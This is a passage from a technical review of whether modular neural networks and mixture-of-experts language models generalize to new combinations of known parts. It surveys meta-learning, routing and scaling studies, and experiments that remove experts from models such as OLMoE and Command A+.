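MAC sometimes learned the same division without a tree. In three of 15 runs with one partner per character, its error was about 0.5 per cent, and different steps of the network attended to the two characters. Separating the two words is therefore the useful property. A general network can learn to do this, but usually doesn't when the training data don't encourage it.

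### A given rule and a search for the parts

In *Modular meta-learning*, Alet, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2018) supplied the rule for combining modules but let the system find the modules and choose which to use for each task. In their clearest test, each task was to learn the sum of two functions from a list of 16, such as a square and a sine wave. The system had 20 modules and was set up to add two of them. It trained on 230 of the 256 possible pairs and never received any of the 16 functions alone.

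The system chose modules by searching instead of using a router to read the input. For a new task, it received a few examples with their answers and looked for the two modules whose sum fitted them best. It started from a random pair and tried swapping modules. It always kept a swap that lowered the error, and it kept one that raised the error from *v* to *v*′ with probability exp((*v* − *v*′)/*T*), where the temperature *T* fell over time. A swap that raises the error by 0.1 has a 37 per cent chance of being kept when *T* is 0.1, but less than 1 per cent when *T* is 0.02. This method, called simulated annealing, keeps the search from settling too early on the modules that happen to look best, as routers do when they collapse.

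The comparison systems were a single network trained on all the tasks together and MAML, a method that finds starting weights from which a network can quickly adapt to a new task. The figures are errors on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 100:

| system | 1 to 4 examples of the new task | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| **one network for all tasks** | 32.7 | 31.9 |
| **MAML** | 19.7 | 8.0 |
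| **recombined modules, weights fixed** | 12.8 | 0.4 |

The training and test tasks may overlap. The 256 pairs count "square plus sine" and "sine plus square" separately, though these are the same function. Unless Alet and colleagues removed such duplicates, about nine in ten test sums of two different functions also appeared in training in the other order.

The modules themselves are better evidence. Together they closely matched all 16 functions that made up the task, except one near zero, so a sum missing from training should work about as well as the others. The rule "add two modules" helped training a great deal, because it matched exactly how Alet and colleagues had made the data. It also made the search easy, since 20 modules can form at most 210 different sums.

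The advantage shrank when the parts were less clear-cut. Another task was to predict how an object moves when a robot pushes it across a surface. With familiar objects, the recombined modules had an error of 16.7, compared with 18.5 for MAML, but every combination of object and surface had occurred in training. With new objects, the modules had an error of 17.1 and MAML 16.9. A later version, *Modular meta-learning in abstract graph networks for combinatorial generalization*, chose a module for each node and connection in a graph, and the graph determined how the modules were combined.

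### Learning the modules and the route together

*Automatically Composing Representation Transformations as a Means for Generalization* (Chang, Levine and colleagues, 2018) introduced the compositional recursive learner, the system that comes closest to the original hope. Like the routing network of 2018, its router picks one module at a time and learns from rewards. It can also reuse a module any number of times and decide when to stop, so the route can grow with the problem.

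The main task was arithmetic in five languages. The system received an expression in one language and had to give the last digit of the result in another. It had two types of module:

- A reducer turns three neighbouring symbols into one, such as "4 × 7" into "8", because the last digit of 28 is 8.
- A translator changes every symbol in the expression in the same way.

The router received the current expression and the name of the target language. At each step it chose a module and, if the module was a reducer, where to apply it. The modules did not receive the name of the target language, which made it harder for them to specialize in whole tasks. The reward was 1 for a right answer, minus 0.01 for each step.

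Five languages give 25 source-target pairs. Training used 20 of them, with each language as the source in four pairs and the target in four. The training data contained 46,200 expressions of two to five terms. The test used the other five pairs, with expressions of five and ten terms.

In one test problem, the system had to turn a ten-term expression in Pig Latin into a Spanish answer. It reduced the expression to a numeral and then translated the numeral into Spanish. Training had included conversions from Pig Latin to numerals and from numerals to Spanish, so the system joined two familiar steps into a new route. Chang and colleagues had not specified numerals as an intermediate step.

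The modules tended to specialize by output language alone, although the designers had expected each one to handle a single pair of languages. Specializing this way probably helped with new pairs, because a module that produces Spanish from several source languages can go at the end of many routes.

The comparison system, a recurrent network without separate modules, did much worse on the withheld pairs. It failed on ten-term expressions even with ten times as much training data, and earlier training on related tasks didn't help. The modular system still got about 60 per cent of 100-term expressions right, where guessing would get 10 per cent.

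The modular system succeeded on withheld combinations, but the ten-term test changed both the language pair and the length. In a similar experiment that used only numerals, and so had no language pairs to combine, the recurrent network learned to handle longer expressions but needed about ten times as much data as the modular system. Some of the modular system's lead on ten terms therefore probably comes from its ability to repeat a step.

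### Modules or curriculum?

Chang and colleagues trained their system on a curriculum that started with two-term expressions and gradually added longer ones. The modular system generalized less well without the curriculum, but the curriculum did not help the recurrent network. The full result therefore depended on both the modules and the curriculum.

The curriculum probably helps because the router and the modules are each hard to train until the other has settled. A two-term expression needs only one reduction and perhaps a translation, so the reward gives much information about each choice. The reducers already work by the time longer expressions are introduced. After the last expressions were added, it still took about a million more training rounds to reach good performance on the withheld pairs.

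Rosenbaum and colleagues likewise attribute this generalization to the curriculum and note that the method requires data with a natural order of difficulty. Arithmetic has one, but many collections of text or photographs don't.

Generalization also depended on which modules were available. With four reducers and no translators, the system fitted the training data but failed on the new language pairs, because the reducers could learn to produce answers directly in particular languages. When Chang and colleagues added five translators, some runs solved every test problem. The system could have fitted the training data without using the translators, so they seem to have made the reusable solution easier to find. The system learned its own routes, but Chang and colleagues had already suggested how to divide the task by supplying one type of module for translating and another for reducing.

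### Digits that are turned, resized and moved

The second experiment of Chang and colleagues is a cleaner test of new combinations. It used handwritten digits that had been rotated, resized or moved to an edge of the image. Training used 16 of the 20 combinations of two such changes, and the other four were split between validation and testing. A further test used 16 three-change combinations, none of which occurred in training.

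The system had to undo changes to a digit so that an existing classifier could recognize it. Its designers supplied the classifier and separate modules for rotating, resizing and moving the digit. They also made the router stop after the same number of steps as there were changes to undo, which was two or three.

| test images | most accurate system |
|---|---|
| **two changes, combination seen in training** | ordinary convolutional network |
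| **two changes, new combination** | single spatial transformer |
| **three changes** | routed modules |

A spatial transformer estimates one geometric correction for the whole image. Because that correction can combine rotation, resizing and movement, the spatial transformer doesn't need to choose modules or put them in order. On new combinations of lengths seen in training, the routed system performed close to the spatial transformer but no better.

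With three changes, the other two systems scored less than a third of the routed system's score. Longer routes are an important kind of new combination, but the router in this experiment also had the number of steps available. The experiment gives good evidence that chained modules can extend to longer problems, but little evidence that they beat a well-suited single network when only the pairing is new.

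### Routing by linguistic labels

Two other systems learned to share modules, but neither was tested on withheld combinations without further training. The first, described in *Recursive Routing Networks* (Cases, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2019), can apply modules from one shared set repeatedly. It judged sentence pairs containing verbs such as "manage" and "fail", and linguists' labels for each verb's behaviour guided its router.

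The project tested its routed network on nested sentences, such as one in which somebody managed to remember to do something, after training it further on such sentences. Routing did help the network learn them. It scored 75.4 per cent, while a comparable unrouted network scored 51.0. *Training a Neural Model to Reason with Implicatives* (Karttunen, 2019) says the project also aimed to generalize from known constructions to similar unseen ones. This is useful too, but a new verb that behaves like a known one is a new part rather than a new combination of known parts.

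Cases and colleagues also added routing to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, after it had trained on a large amount of text. They made several copies of some of its components and let the router choose among them. The figures are accuracies on the main test set and on a harder one, labelled "mismatch":

| system | main test | mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| **simple network that ignores word order, unrouted** | 57.3% | 53.4% |
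| **same network, routed word by word** | 75.6% | 71.1% |
| **transformer, unrouted** | 88.1% | 85.6% |
| **transformer, routed attention layers** | 87.9% | 86.0% |
| **transformer, routed blocks** | 88.2% | 85.3% |
| **transformer, routed classifier** | 86.1% | 73.5% |

Routing improved the simple network by about 18 points on both tests but gave the transformer no clear benefit. Routing the transformer's classifier lowered its score by 12 points on the harder test. The transformer results come from the best of five training runs, so differences of a few tenths are not meaningful. The transformer had also learned from far more text, so its scores are not a fair standard for judging the simple network's design. The results do show that a large benefit from routing in a weak network may not persist in a stronger one.

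The second system, from *Combining Modular Skills in Multitask Learning* (2022), has a shared set of modules called skills and learns a table of which skills each task uses. If one task uses skills 1 and 3 and another uses 2 and 3, a new task might use 1 and 2. Given a few examples of a new task, the system learns a new row of the table but also continues training the skills. Success on the new task can therefore come from changing the skills as well as from recombining them, whereas Alet and colleagues kept their modules' weights fixed.

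### Ordinary networks and the choice of training data

Most of the monolithic networks in these comparisons date from 2018 or earlier, and their failures depended heavily on the training data. MAC's error on SQOOP fell from 13.7 to 0.5 per cent as training went from 3 to 51 per cent of the pairs. Bahdanau and colleagues count even the 0.5 per cent result as a failure, because the questions are so simple and some runs had errors of about 2 per cent. But 99.5 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs is much closer to a success if the question is whether a network needs a built-in layout to combine known parts.

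The image networks that Uselis and colleagues tested in 2025 followed the same pattern, generalizing well on most datasets once training covered most of the grid. The required share differs between tasks, but in both cases training on more combinations provided much of the benefit of a layout supplied by people. The tree generalized from very few combinations, but it did so reliably only when people also told each module which word to use.

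A transformer can also learn much of the composition rule from its training data. Lake and Baroni reported meeting Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with an ordinary transformer that had no designed route and learned its rules from the many small languages in its training data. Checks by Woydt and colleagues in 2025 and by Goodale and Mascarenhas in 2026 suggest that it learned some reusable rules but did not apply them reliably to every case the rules cover.

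## Under what conditions does a modular network generalize to new combinations?

A network may fail on new combinations because it has the wrong modules, the wrong routes or too little variety in its training data. Question-answering and arithmetic tests seldom separate these causes. Some researchers therefore generate data from parts they have chosen, so that they can check whether each module has learned one of the parts and vary which combinations occur in training.

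### Given routes and learned routes

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data from between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest version, each example consists of two random numbers and the name of a rule, which determines how to weight the numbers. If rule 1 is 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ and rule 2 is *x*₁ − 2*x*₂, the inputs 1 and 2 give 5 under rule 1 and −3 under rule 2. All the systems received the name of the rule, and the modular ones had one module per rule:

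| system | how it weights its modules |
|---|---|
| **monolithic** | it has only one network |
| **learned routes, full input** | by learned scores that depend on the numbers and the rule |
| **learned routes, rule only** | by a learned gate that receives only the rule |
| **given routes** | by a fixed assignment of one module to each rule |

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks. Those with given routes did best in most comparisons, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. Networks with learned routes generally beat monolithic networks, but often only by a small margin, and the monolithic networks were sometimes better when there were few rules. Hiding the numbers from the gate helped the networks with learned routes, but they still did worse than those with given routes.

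To find out why, Mittal and colleagues measured collapse and specialization separately. One of their collapse scores is 1 − *R* × *p*, where *R* is the number of modules and *p* is the share of examples that go to the least used one. One of their specialization scores is 1 − *I* / log *R*, where *I* is the mutual information between rule and module. Zero is best on both. With four equally common rules, three possible divisions score as follows:

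| division of the rules | collapse | lack of specialization |
|---|---|---|
| **one module per rule** | 0 | 0 |
| **a random module each time** | 0 | 1 |
| **one module takes two rules, one is unused** | 1 | 0.25 |

The learned routes specialized better than random ones but much less than the given ones. Both collapse and poor specialization got worse as the number of rules grew. A gate that receives the rule's name has enough information to choose the right module, so these failures come from training. Mittal and colleagues used the same generic settings throughout, so better settings might reduce the failures.

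The study also tested the networks on unfamiliar inputs, but these were larger numbers or sequences of a different length, not withheld combinations. It therefore measures how far learned routes fall short of a known good division of the task, but not how much a good division helps with new combinations.

### What a module must not receive

A module can be given the right task and still learn it in the wrong way. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. One of its datasets has eight objects that vary in size, shape and colour, with two possible values for each feature. The network receives these three features and a separate input for each object that identifies it. Some of the network's outputs depend only on the features, while others are unique to one object.

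The network can produce the feature-based outputs by learning a rule with one weight per feature or by memorizing the answer for each name tag. Both fit the training data, but only the rule works for a new object. Learning the rule takes three suitable examples, while memorizing every answer takes all eight. Three objects chosen at random determine the rule 57 per cent of the time, and four do so 91 per cent of the time.

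Jarvis and colleagues worked out what linear networks learn from small random starting weights:

| design | what the feature-based outputs depend on |
|---|---|
| **one network for everything** | features and name tags |
| **separate hidden layers for the two kinds of output** | features and name tags |
| **separate inputs, hidden layers and outputs** | features only |

They proved that the first two designs never learn a purely feature-based rule for any dataset of this kind, but by their strict standard, any influence from the name tags counts as a failure. Suppose a linear network must output 1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones, and trains on four of the eight objects, chosen so that the features are uncorrelated. If each name tag is an input of strength 1, four fifths of the network's answer comes from the colour and one fifth from the tag. A new object's tag was never switched on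 in training, so a new red object gets 0.8 instead of 1. If the tags have strength 4, only a fifth of the answer comes from the colour, and a new red object gets 0.2.

The practical harm therefore depends on how easily the network can recognize individual examples. Jarvis and colleagues describe a module meant to learn "red" from photographs in which many of the red things are Ferraris. The module may learn to detect features of cars, and then do badly at finding a red ball.

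Jarvis and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on images of three handwritten digits, which together form a number from 0 to 999. The networks had to name each digit and also pick the whole number from a list of 1,000. When one network learned both tasks, it generalized poorly on the separate digits. When each task had its own set of layers, half the size, the error on the separate digits was close to zero on both training and test images. Separation clearly helped, but the researchers chose where to separate the network, and they leave open how training could find the right place.

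### Do ordinary networks reuse their parts?

A monolithic network might develop modules of its own during training. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for them as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a subtask, and learn which weights to keep and which to set to zero. This second round of training rewards accuracy on the subtask and penalizes every weight it keeps.
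3. Test the network with only the kept weights, or with only the others.

One network received four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and had to output the last two digits of *a* + *b* and of *c* + *d*. A single adding module could have served both sums. The figures are accuracies for a recurrent network:

| weights left in the network | *a* + *b* | *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|
| **all** | 100% | 100% |
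| **only those needed for *a* + *b*** | 100% | 1% |
| **all except those needed for *a* + *b*** | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would get 1 per cent right, so the network had learned addition twice, in almost entirely separate sets of weights. A feedforward network gave similar results, even though it received only one pair of numbers at a time and could easily have used the same weights for both pairs.

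A network that had to either add or multiply the same two numbers partly separated the two operations, especially in its middle layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks tend to use different weights for different operations, but tend not to reuse the same weights when an operation recurs in a different place. Whether two computations share weights depends more on whether they share inputs and outputs than on whether they perform the same operation.

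A network that learns a second copy of an operation, instead of reusing the first, can struggle with new combinations because each copy has to learn from its own examples. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all kinds of command, such as "jump twice", to translate them into actions. They then used a set of commands in which "jump" occurred only by itself to choose which weights to keep. The remaining weights did badly on commands that combined "jump" with other words. In a recurrent network, this step had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action. If the network had used one set of weights for "jump" and another for "twice", the limited set of commands should have needed both. The test is harsh, since it may also remove weights that a reusable rule needs only occasionally, but it gave similar results on mathematics problems.

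Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks rarely reuse an operation because data from different places is hard to bring to it in the same format. The weights that move the data also transform it. A router can move data without changing it, which is a reason to build one into the network.

### How much separation it takes

Dividing a network into parts doesn't guarantee that the parts will specialize. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), an early version of a study published in 2025, Béna and Goodman connected two recurrent networks of 100 units each. Each network received one handwritten digit, and the system had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The networks therefore needed to share only whether each digit was odd or even.

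They varied the number of connections in each direction from one to all 10,000, and measured how far each network specialized in its own digit. Specialization began to rise on two of their three measures only when fewer than 1 per cent of the possible connections were present. The third measure, based on weight masks like those of Csordás and colleagues, rose substantially only below about 11 per cent. So a network whose wiring looks clearly divided may still mix its functions.

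Cook and colleagues studied experts of unequal size, which needed other kinds of pressure. Their system had three layers, each with a large expert, a small expert and a connection that skipped the layer, and it learned 82 short decision tasks. They trained it 20 times and compared how much computation each task used, and the average correlation between runs was only 0.03. A penalty for using larger experts raised the correlation to 0.15, and relaxing that penalty on tasks where the system did badly raised it to 0.71. Some of this agreement is built in, because the penalty applies to the same quantity that the correlation compares.

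The routes in the original system also depended on experts that seemed unimportant. When Cook and colleagues switched off every expert that supplied less than 2.5 per cent of a layer's output, accuracy fell from 98.2 to 16.4 per cent. After they trained the system with little-used experts randomly switched off, the same kind of test cut accuracy only from about 86 to about 75 per cent, but accuracy before any expert was removed was around 12 points lower than in the original system. Neither study tested withheld combinations, so they show only how to obtain specialized parts.

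### Which combinations training must cover

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, proved when a modular network must handle every combination of its parts. They generated tasks from *M* hidden modules, each of which is a set of weights for the same small network. A task multiplies a few of these sets by different strengths and adds them up:

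*W* = Σₘ *z*ₘΘₘ

Here Θₘ is module *m*, *z*ₘ is its strength in the task (zero if the task doesn't use it), and *W* is the resulting set of weights. This is a form of soft routing that blends the modules' weights instead of their outputs. The learner has the same structure but receives only inputs and answers. It fits the strengths to each task's examples and adjusts its modules over many tasks.

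Suppose the learner fits the training tasks perfectly, with unlimited examples of each. Apart from some technical assumptions, the theorem has three conditions:

- **Compositional support:** every module occurs in at least one training task.
- **Connected support:** the training tasks form a single linked group, where two tasks are linked if they have a module in common.
- **Matching size:** the learner has as many modules and hidden units as the system that generated the tasks.

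The learner then gets every combination right, including those with more modules than any training task. Connected support is the least obvious condition. In this example, adapted from Schug and colleagues, there are six modules and each task uses two:

| | module 1 | module 2 | module 3 | module 4 | module 5 | module 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **task A** | ● | ● | | | | |
| **task B** | | ● | ● | | | |
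| **task C** | | | ● | ● | | |
| **task D** | | | | ● | ● | |
| **task E** | | | | | ● | ● |
| **new task** | ● | | | | | ● |

Without task C, every module still occurs in training, but no task combines any of modules 1 to 3 with any of modules 4 to 6. The learner can then fit all the remaining tasks perfectly and still fail on the new task.

To see why, suppose that the small network has two hidden units and that its answer is the sum of their outputs. Each unit outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For a certain input, module 1 contributes 3 to unit 1 and nothing to unit 2, which we can write as (3, 0). Module 5 contributes (5, 1) and module 6 contributes (−3, 0). The learner could have the two units the wrong way round in modules 4, 5 and 6:

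| task | correct modules | learner's modules |
|---|---|---|
| **E (modules 5 and 6)** | (5, 1) + (−3, 0) = (2, 1), answer 3 | (1, 5) + (0, −3) = (1, 2), answer 3 |
| **new (modules 1 and 6)** | (3, 0) + (−3, 0) = (0, 0), answer 0 | (3, 0) + (0, −3) = (3, −3), answer 3 |

The swap doesn't affect task E, because both of its modules are swapped. It matters only when a task combines a swapped module with an unswapped one, as task C does, so including task C in training would reveal the mistake. The routes that read English or French numbers failed for the same reason, since English addition and French subtraction have no module in common.

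As long as the tasks are linked, the theorem requires few of them. A chain like the one in the table links six modules with 5 of the 15 possible pairs, and 20 modules with 19 of the 190. Three tasks with randomly chosen strengths are enough for each pair.

Pure selection, where every training task uses exactly one module, does not meet these conditions. All the modules occur in training, but no two of them are linked. Learners that Schug and colleagues trained this way did badly on new tasks, as the theory predicts.

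In experiments with limited data, Schug and colleagues compared modular learners with two monolithic ones, MAML and the related method ANIL, which shares most of a network across tasks and fits a new output layer for each. Only the modular learners did well on withheld combinations, but they did worse than the monolithic learners when training left out one module. The modular learners also did better in two simulated worlds. In one of these, an agent had to find an object in a maze and perform the right action on it.

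Accuracy fell when new tasks combined more modules than the training tasks had, although the theorem covers this case. A little extra capacity made training easier, but with more than about twice the necessary modules or eight times the necessary hidden units, the learner recovered the true modules less well on tasks with all-or-nothing module strengths. At the extreme, a learner could have one module per training task, like the seven experts for seven pairs in the colour-shape grid. The theorem also assumes a perfect fit, which training may not reach.

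The theorem also does not cover the router, because the learner chooses its modules for a new task by fitting examples of that task, as Alet and colleagues' system did.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) studies how modules fit together in a model of reasoning in which choices at one level restrict the choices at another. Its theorem guarantees that known modules will fit together in a new combination if training supports every local arrangement in it, meaning every way its parts join. In experiments that withheld some skills and routing mechanisms, training on the missing skills one at a time did not repair long chains of reasoning. The training data also had to include examples that combined several steps.

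### How many examples modules can save

The theory in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* is about how many examples a network needs to reach a given error, not which combinations the examples cover. For a monolithic network, that number grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the input can vary. The number of experts can grow the same way when each expert covers one region of the input.

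A modular network can avoid this growth if the right answer is a sum of simple functions, each depending on only a few quantities computed from the input. Each module then has to cover only the few quantities its function depends on. In the paper's model, the number of examples needed for a given error no longer depends on the number of input dimensions.

This result relies on the strong assumptions that a network's output is a linear function of its weights and that the modules' outputs are summed, as in the two-module solution to the colour-shape grid. It also does not account for the difficulty of training. In practice, modular networks still needed more examples as the number of dimensions grew.

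The study's procedure for preparing the modules reduces the difficulty. For each possible choice of module inputs, it calculates how large the modules' weights would have to be to fit the training data exactly. It then looks for the choice that needs the smallest weights, on the theory that data is harder to fit when a module receives the wrong inputs. Modules prepared this way did nearly as well as modules that received the correct inputs from the start.

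A modular network with ordinary training did worse than a monolithic one on sine waves, but it did better in a variant where each module's input was the distance from a learned point. With five modules, the average test error was 1.30 for the monolithic network, 0.56 for the modular network with ordinary training and 0.39 for a modular network prepared by the procedure. Modules can therefore reduce the number of training examples needed even without special preparation, though not reliably.

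### Can scale replace built-in modules?

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that monolithic networks can also learn the kind of task Schug and colleagues had used. They gave an ordinary fully connected network an input and a description of the task, and tested it on tasks withheld from training. With 16 modules, combining up to three per task at six possible strengths each gives about 125,000 tasks.

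Performance on the withheld tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew. The number of training tasks needed for good performance grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. Given enough data, larger networks did better, although they had more capacity to memorize the training tasks.

The form of the description mattered little once the networks were large enough. The scores below are for withheld tasks and give the share of the variation in the right answers that the network predicted:

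| description of the task | score |
|---|---|
| **list of module strengths** | 1.00 |
| **sentence** | 1.00 |
| **list scrambled by another network** | 0.95 |
| **examples with answers** | 0.97 |

Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a monolithic network can come within an error of *ε* on every task with a number of neurons proportional to 1/√*ε* + *M*, where *M* is the number of modules. Each extra module adds only a fixed number of neurons, while the number of combinations grows exponentially, so the network doesn't need a separate set of neurons for each combination. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a network.

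This seems to contradict the proof by Jarvis and colleagues that an undivided network never learns a pure rule. The name-tag example suggests how both can be true. If the features are uncorrelated and the tags have strength 1, the share of the answer that comes from the colour is *n* / (*n* + 1) for *n* training objects, which is 0.8 for four objects and 0.99 for 100. The network never ignores the tags completely, but with enough objects their effect becomes negligible.

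The failure of MAML and ANIL in the earlier experiments is also compatible with this result. Those methods had to infer each new task from a few examples by adjusting their weights, while the fully connected network received a complete description of the task and kept its weights fixed. The same difference may explain why extra size harmed the modular learners. A learner with spare modules can use a separate one for each training task, whereas the fully connected network has no modules to divide among tasks.

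Even at scale, the monolithic networks did worse when a module was missing from training or when the tasks fell into unconnected groups. Redhardt and colleagues proved that no learner is guaranteed to succeed on unconnected tasks, because different sets of modules would produce the same training data. Making a few modules especially common did no harm, but making a few especially rare did, probably because a network can memorize a module's few appearances.

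The results undermine the claim that combinatorial generalization requires built-in modules, but not the claim that modules can help. The theory of modular networks predicts that modules reduce the amount of training data a network needs. Redhardt and colleagues did not test this prediction. They measured how many training tasks a monolithic network needs, without comparing it to a modular one. They did find that transformers needed fewer tasks than fully connected networks, and they agree that a network's design affects how much data it needs.

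Successful monolithic networks may also have a kind of modularity. Redhardt and colleagues trained a simple linear decoder to read the strength of each module from the network's hidden units. Networks did better on withheld tasks when the decoder worked better. Those that failed had often lost this information in their deeper layers, even when it was given directly in the input. The same relation held for image generators that had to combine several concepts in one picture. But a network can hold separate information about each part without having a reusable set of weights for it, and the decoder can't be used to determine whether a network has learned the same operation several times, as the adding networks had.

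Making a network larger may not help if the training data stay the same. *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual reasoning tasks, compared transformers with 1, 5 and 25 million weights, each trained on 100,000 examples, and found that the larger ones were not significantly better on new combinations. This is consistent with Redhardt and colleagues' finding that larger networks do better if they have enough data, and with Uselis and colleagues' finding that image networks needed more combinations rather than more pictures.

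Guaranteeing coverage requires knowing the parts from which the data were made. Redhardt and colleagues knew them because they generated the tasks themselves. Photographs and ordinary text usually come without a list of parts, so nobody can check whether every part occurs often enough or whether the training examples link them all.

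## Do the experts in current language models act as reusable parts?

Ordinary text doesn't come with a list of its reusable parts, so researchers have to judge a language model's experts in other ways. They can record which tokens the router sends to each expert, or remove an expert and measure how much worse the model performs. These two methods often give conflicting results.

### An expert's share of the work

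A transformer passes every token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention stage brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a feed-forward block processes each token separately. Each stage adds its output to the token's hidden state, a list of numbers carried through the layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. The router chooses a few experts separately for each token in each layer.

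OLMoE, for example, has 16 layers of 64 experts and runs eight per layer, so each token passes through 128 experts. A single layer allows about 4.4 billion sets of eight. In the 1991 systems, a single expert usually produced the whole output. The current design combines modules in all three ways, since the router selects eight experts, the layer blends their outputs, and the layers run in sequence.

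The first routing analyses tested whether experts specialized by subject. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) found that biology abstracts and philosophy papers used the experts in very similar proportions, while indentation in computer code always went to the same ones. *OpenMoE* (2024) found that routing depended mainly on the token itself rather than its context. In *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024), experts specialized weakly by topic when routing was per sequence, and not at all when it was per token. *OLMoE* (2024) found that its model's experts did specialize by subject, and that 40 per cent of the way through training, up to about 80 per cent of the router's choices already matched its final ones.

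Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suggest that Mixtral's experts differed so little because they began as copies of one trained network. But *RouterInterp* (2026) repeated the Mixtral analysis on a newer model and again found no general division by subject, although a few experts strongly favoured one kind of text.

### Use and need

Routing counts can't show which tasks depend on an expert. Suppose an expert handles 30 per cent of the tokens in computer code and few tokens elsewhere. Removing it might harm performance only on code, which would make it a code module. Removing it might also harm performance on mathematics, if the few tokens it handles there are crucial, or have no effect, if other experts can do the same work.

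Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four statistics, such as how often the router picks an expert, that engineers use to decide which experts a model can do without. They used three language models and 200 tokens in each of five layers. For each token, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic and, separately, the one that ranked lowest. If the statistic measured importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should have done more harm. In 60 comparisons, no statistic reliably predicted the harm.

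The likely reason is redundancy. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE, removing seven of a token's eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083, or about 9 per cent in perplexity. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431, or about 54 per cent in perplexity. These tests changed only one layer at a time, so later layers could compensate. Removing experts from every layer at once might raise the loss far more.

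### Six predictions about Command A+

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, removed whole groups of experts from Command A+, an open model with 218 billion weights. Each of its layers has 128 experts, eight of which run for each token, and a shared expert that always runs. The test had four steps:

1. They ran labelled texts through the model and recorded which experts it used. For each of six kinds of material, they listed the 16 experts most strongly associated with it and called them a family.
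2. Before removing anything, they registered six predictions, one per family. Each predicted that removing the family would harm its own material and largely spare the rest.
3. They blocked one family at a time, so that the router had to use its next choices, and measured how much the loss rose on each kind of material.
4. For comparison, they blocked about ten random sets of 16 experts.

A family counted as a module if it passed two tests. The harm to its own material had to exceed the average harm from random sets by more than two standard deviations, and the largest harm to other material could be at most a third of the harm to its own. A stricter rule required a family to pass even at the unfavourable ends of the 95 per cent confidence intervals. In this table, a rise of 0.69 means that the model gives the right token half its former probability:

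| family | rise in loss on own material | level to beat (random sets) | largest rise elsewhere | basic rule | strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arabic** | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | pass | pass |
| **Spanish** | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | pass, by 0.002 | fail |
| **Chinese** | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | fail | fail |
| **mathematics** | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | pass | fail |
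| **code** | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | fail, by 0.009 | fail |
| **general reasoning** | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | fail | fail |

Only the Arabic family of experts was clearly a module. Removing it raised perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. Four of the other five families also mattered more to their own material than random experts did, but they were not selective enough to be clearly modules.

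Several families looked like modules on one measure but not on another. Removing the Spanish family had a selective effect on one collection of texts, but on Wikipedia articles it also harmed Arabic. Removing the mathematics family seemed selective when Salomone and colleagues measured the probability of correct solutions. When they counted correct answers, accuracy fell by 16 points on mathematics and 11 on general questions, though these tests had only 25 and 80 questions. Removing the code family greatly raised the loss on the text of programming problems but didn't change how many of 60 problems the model solved.

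Salomone and colleagues repeated the test with the model's weights at full precision and got almost the same results, except that Spanish now narrowly failed the basic rule. To check the method, they also examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is known to use different experts for languages and for tasks, and found that division again. But the check they report compares which experts the model used, not the effects of removing them.

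The method for choosing the families may also have hidden some modules. The study identifies experts only by number, such as the two (30 and 86) shared by the Spanish and Arabic families, and seems to block the same numbers in every layer. But expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next, so a family may mix experts with unrelated functions.

Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates easily because it has its own script and vocabulary, while mathematics, code and general reasoning share computations. If so, failing this test isn't evidence against reusable parts, because an expert that did arithmetic wherever it occurred would fail by serving all three subjects.

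### Experts with narrower jobs

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) make the best case that experts have jobs of this narrower kind in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They first looked for single neurons that detect one of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a feature of computer code. In 12 models, neurons inside experts did this better than neurons in ordinary feed-forward blocks, especially when the model ran a small share of its experts. The advantage held when they compared OLMoE with a monolithic model of about the same total size. However, they tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting.

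One language model then described what each expert does, based on 20 passages in which the expert's output was largest. Another model used the description to distinguish passages that activated the expert from those that didn't. It scored above 0.8 for most experts, where 1 is perfect. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and another completes chemical names. Because the descriptions are based on an expert's largest outputs, they may not fit what it does for most of its tokens.

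To test the descriptions, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. One expert was supposed to help complete idioms, so in "the elephant in the room" it should run at the second "the" and raise the score of "room". In most cases, the expert being tested was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. Only eight experts in a layer run at a time, so this shows little more than that the router picked the right expert, though it did so far more often than the one time in eight expected by chance. In sentences written for other experts, the expert was idle 80 per cent of the time, which is less than the 87.5 per cent of tokens for which an average expert is idle.

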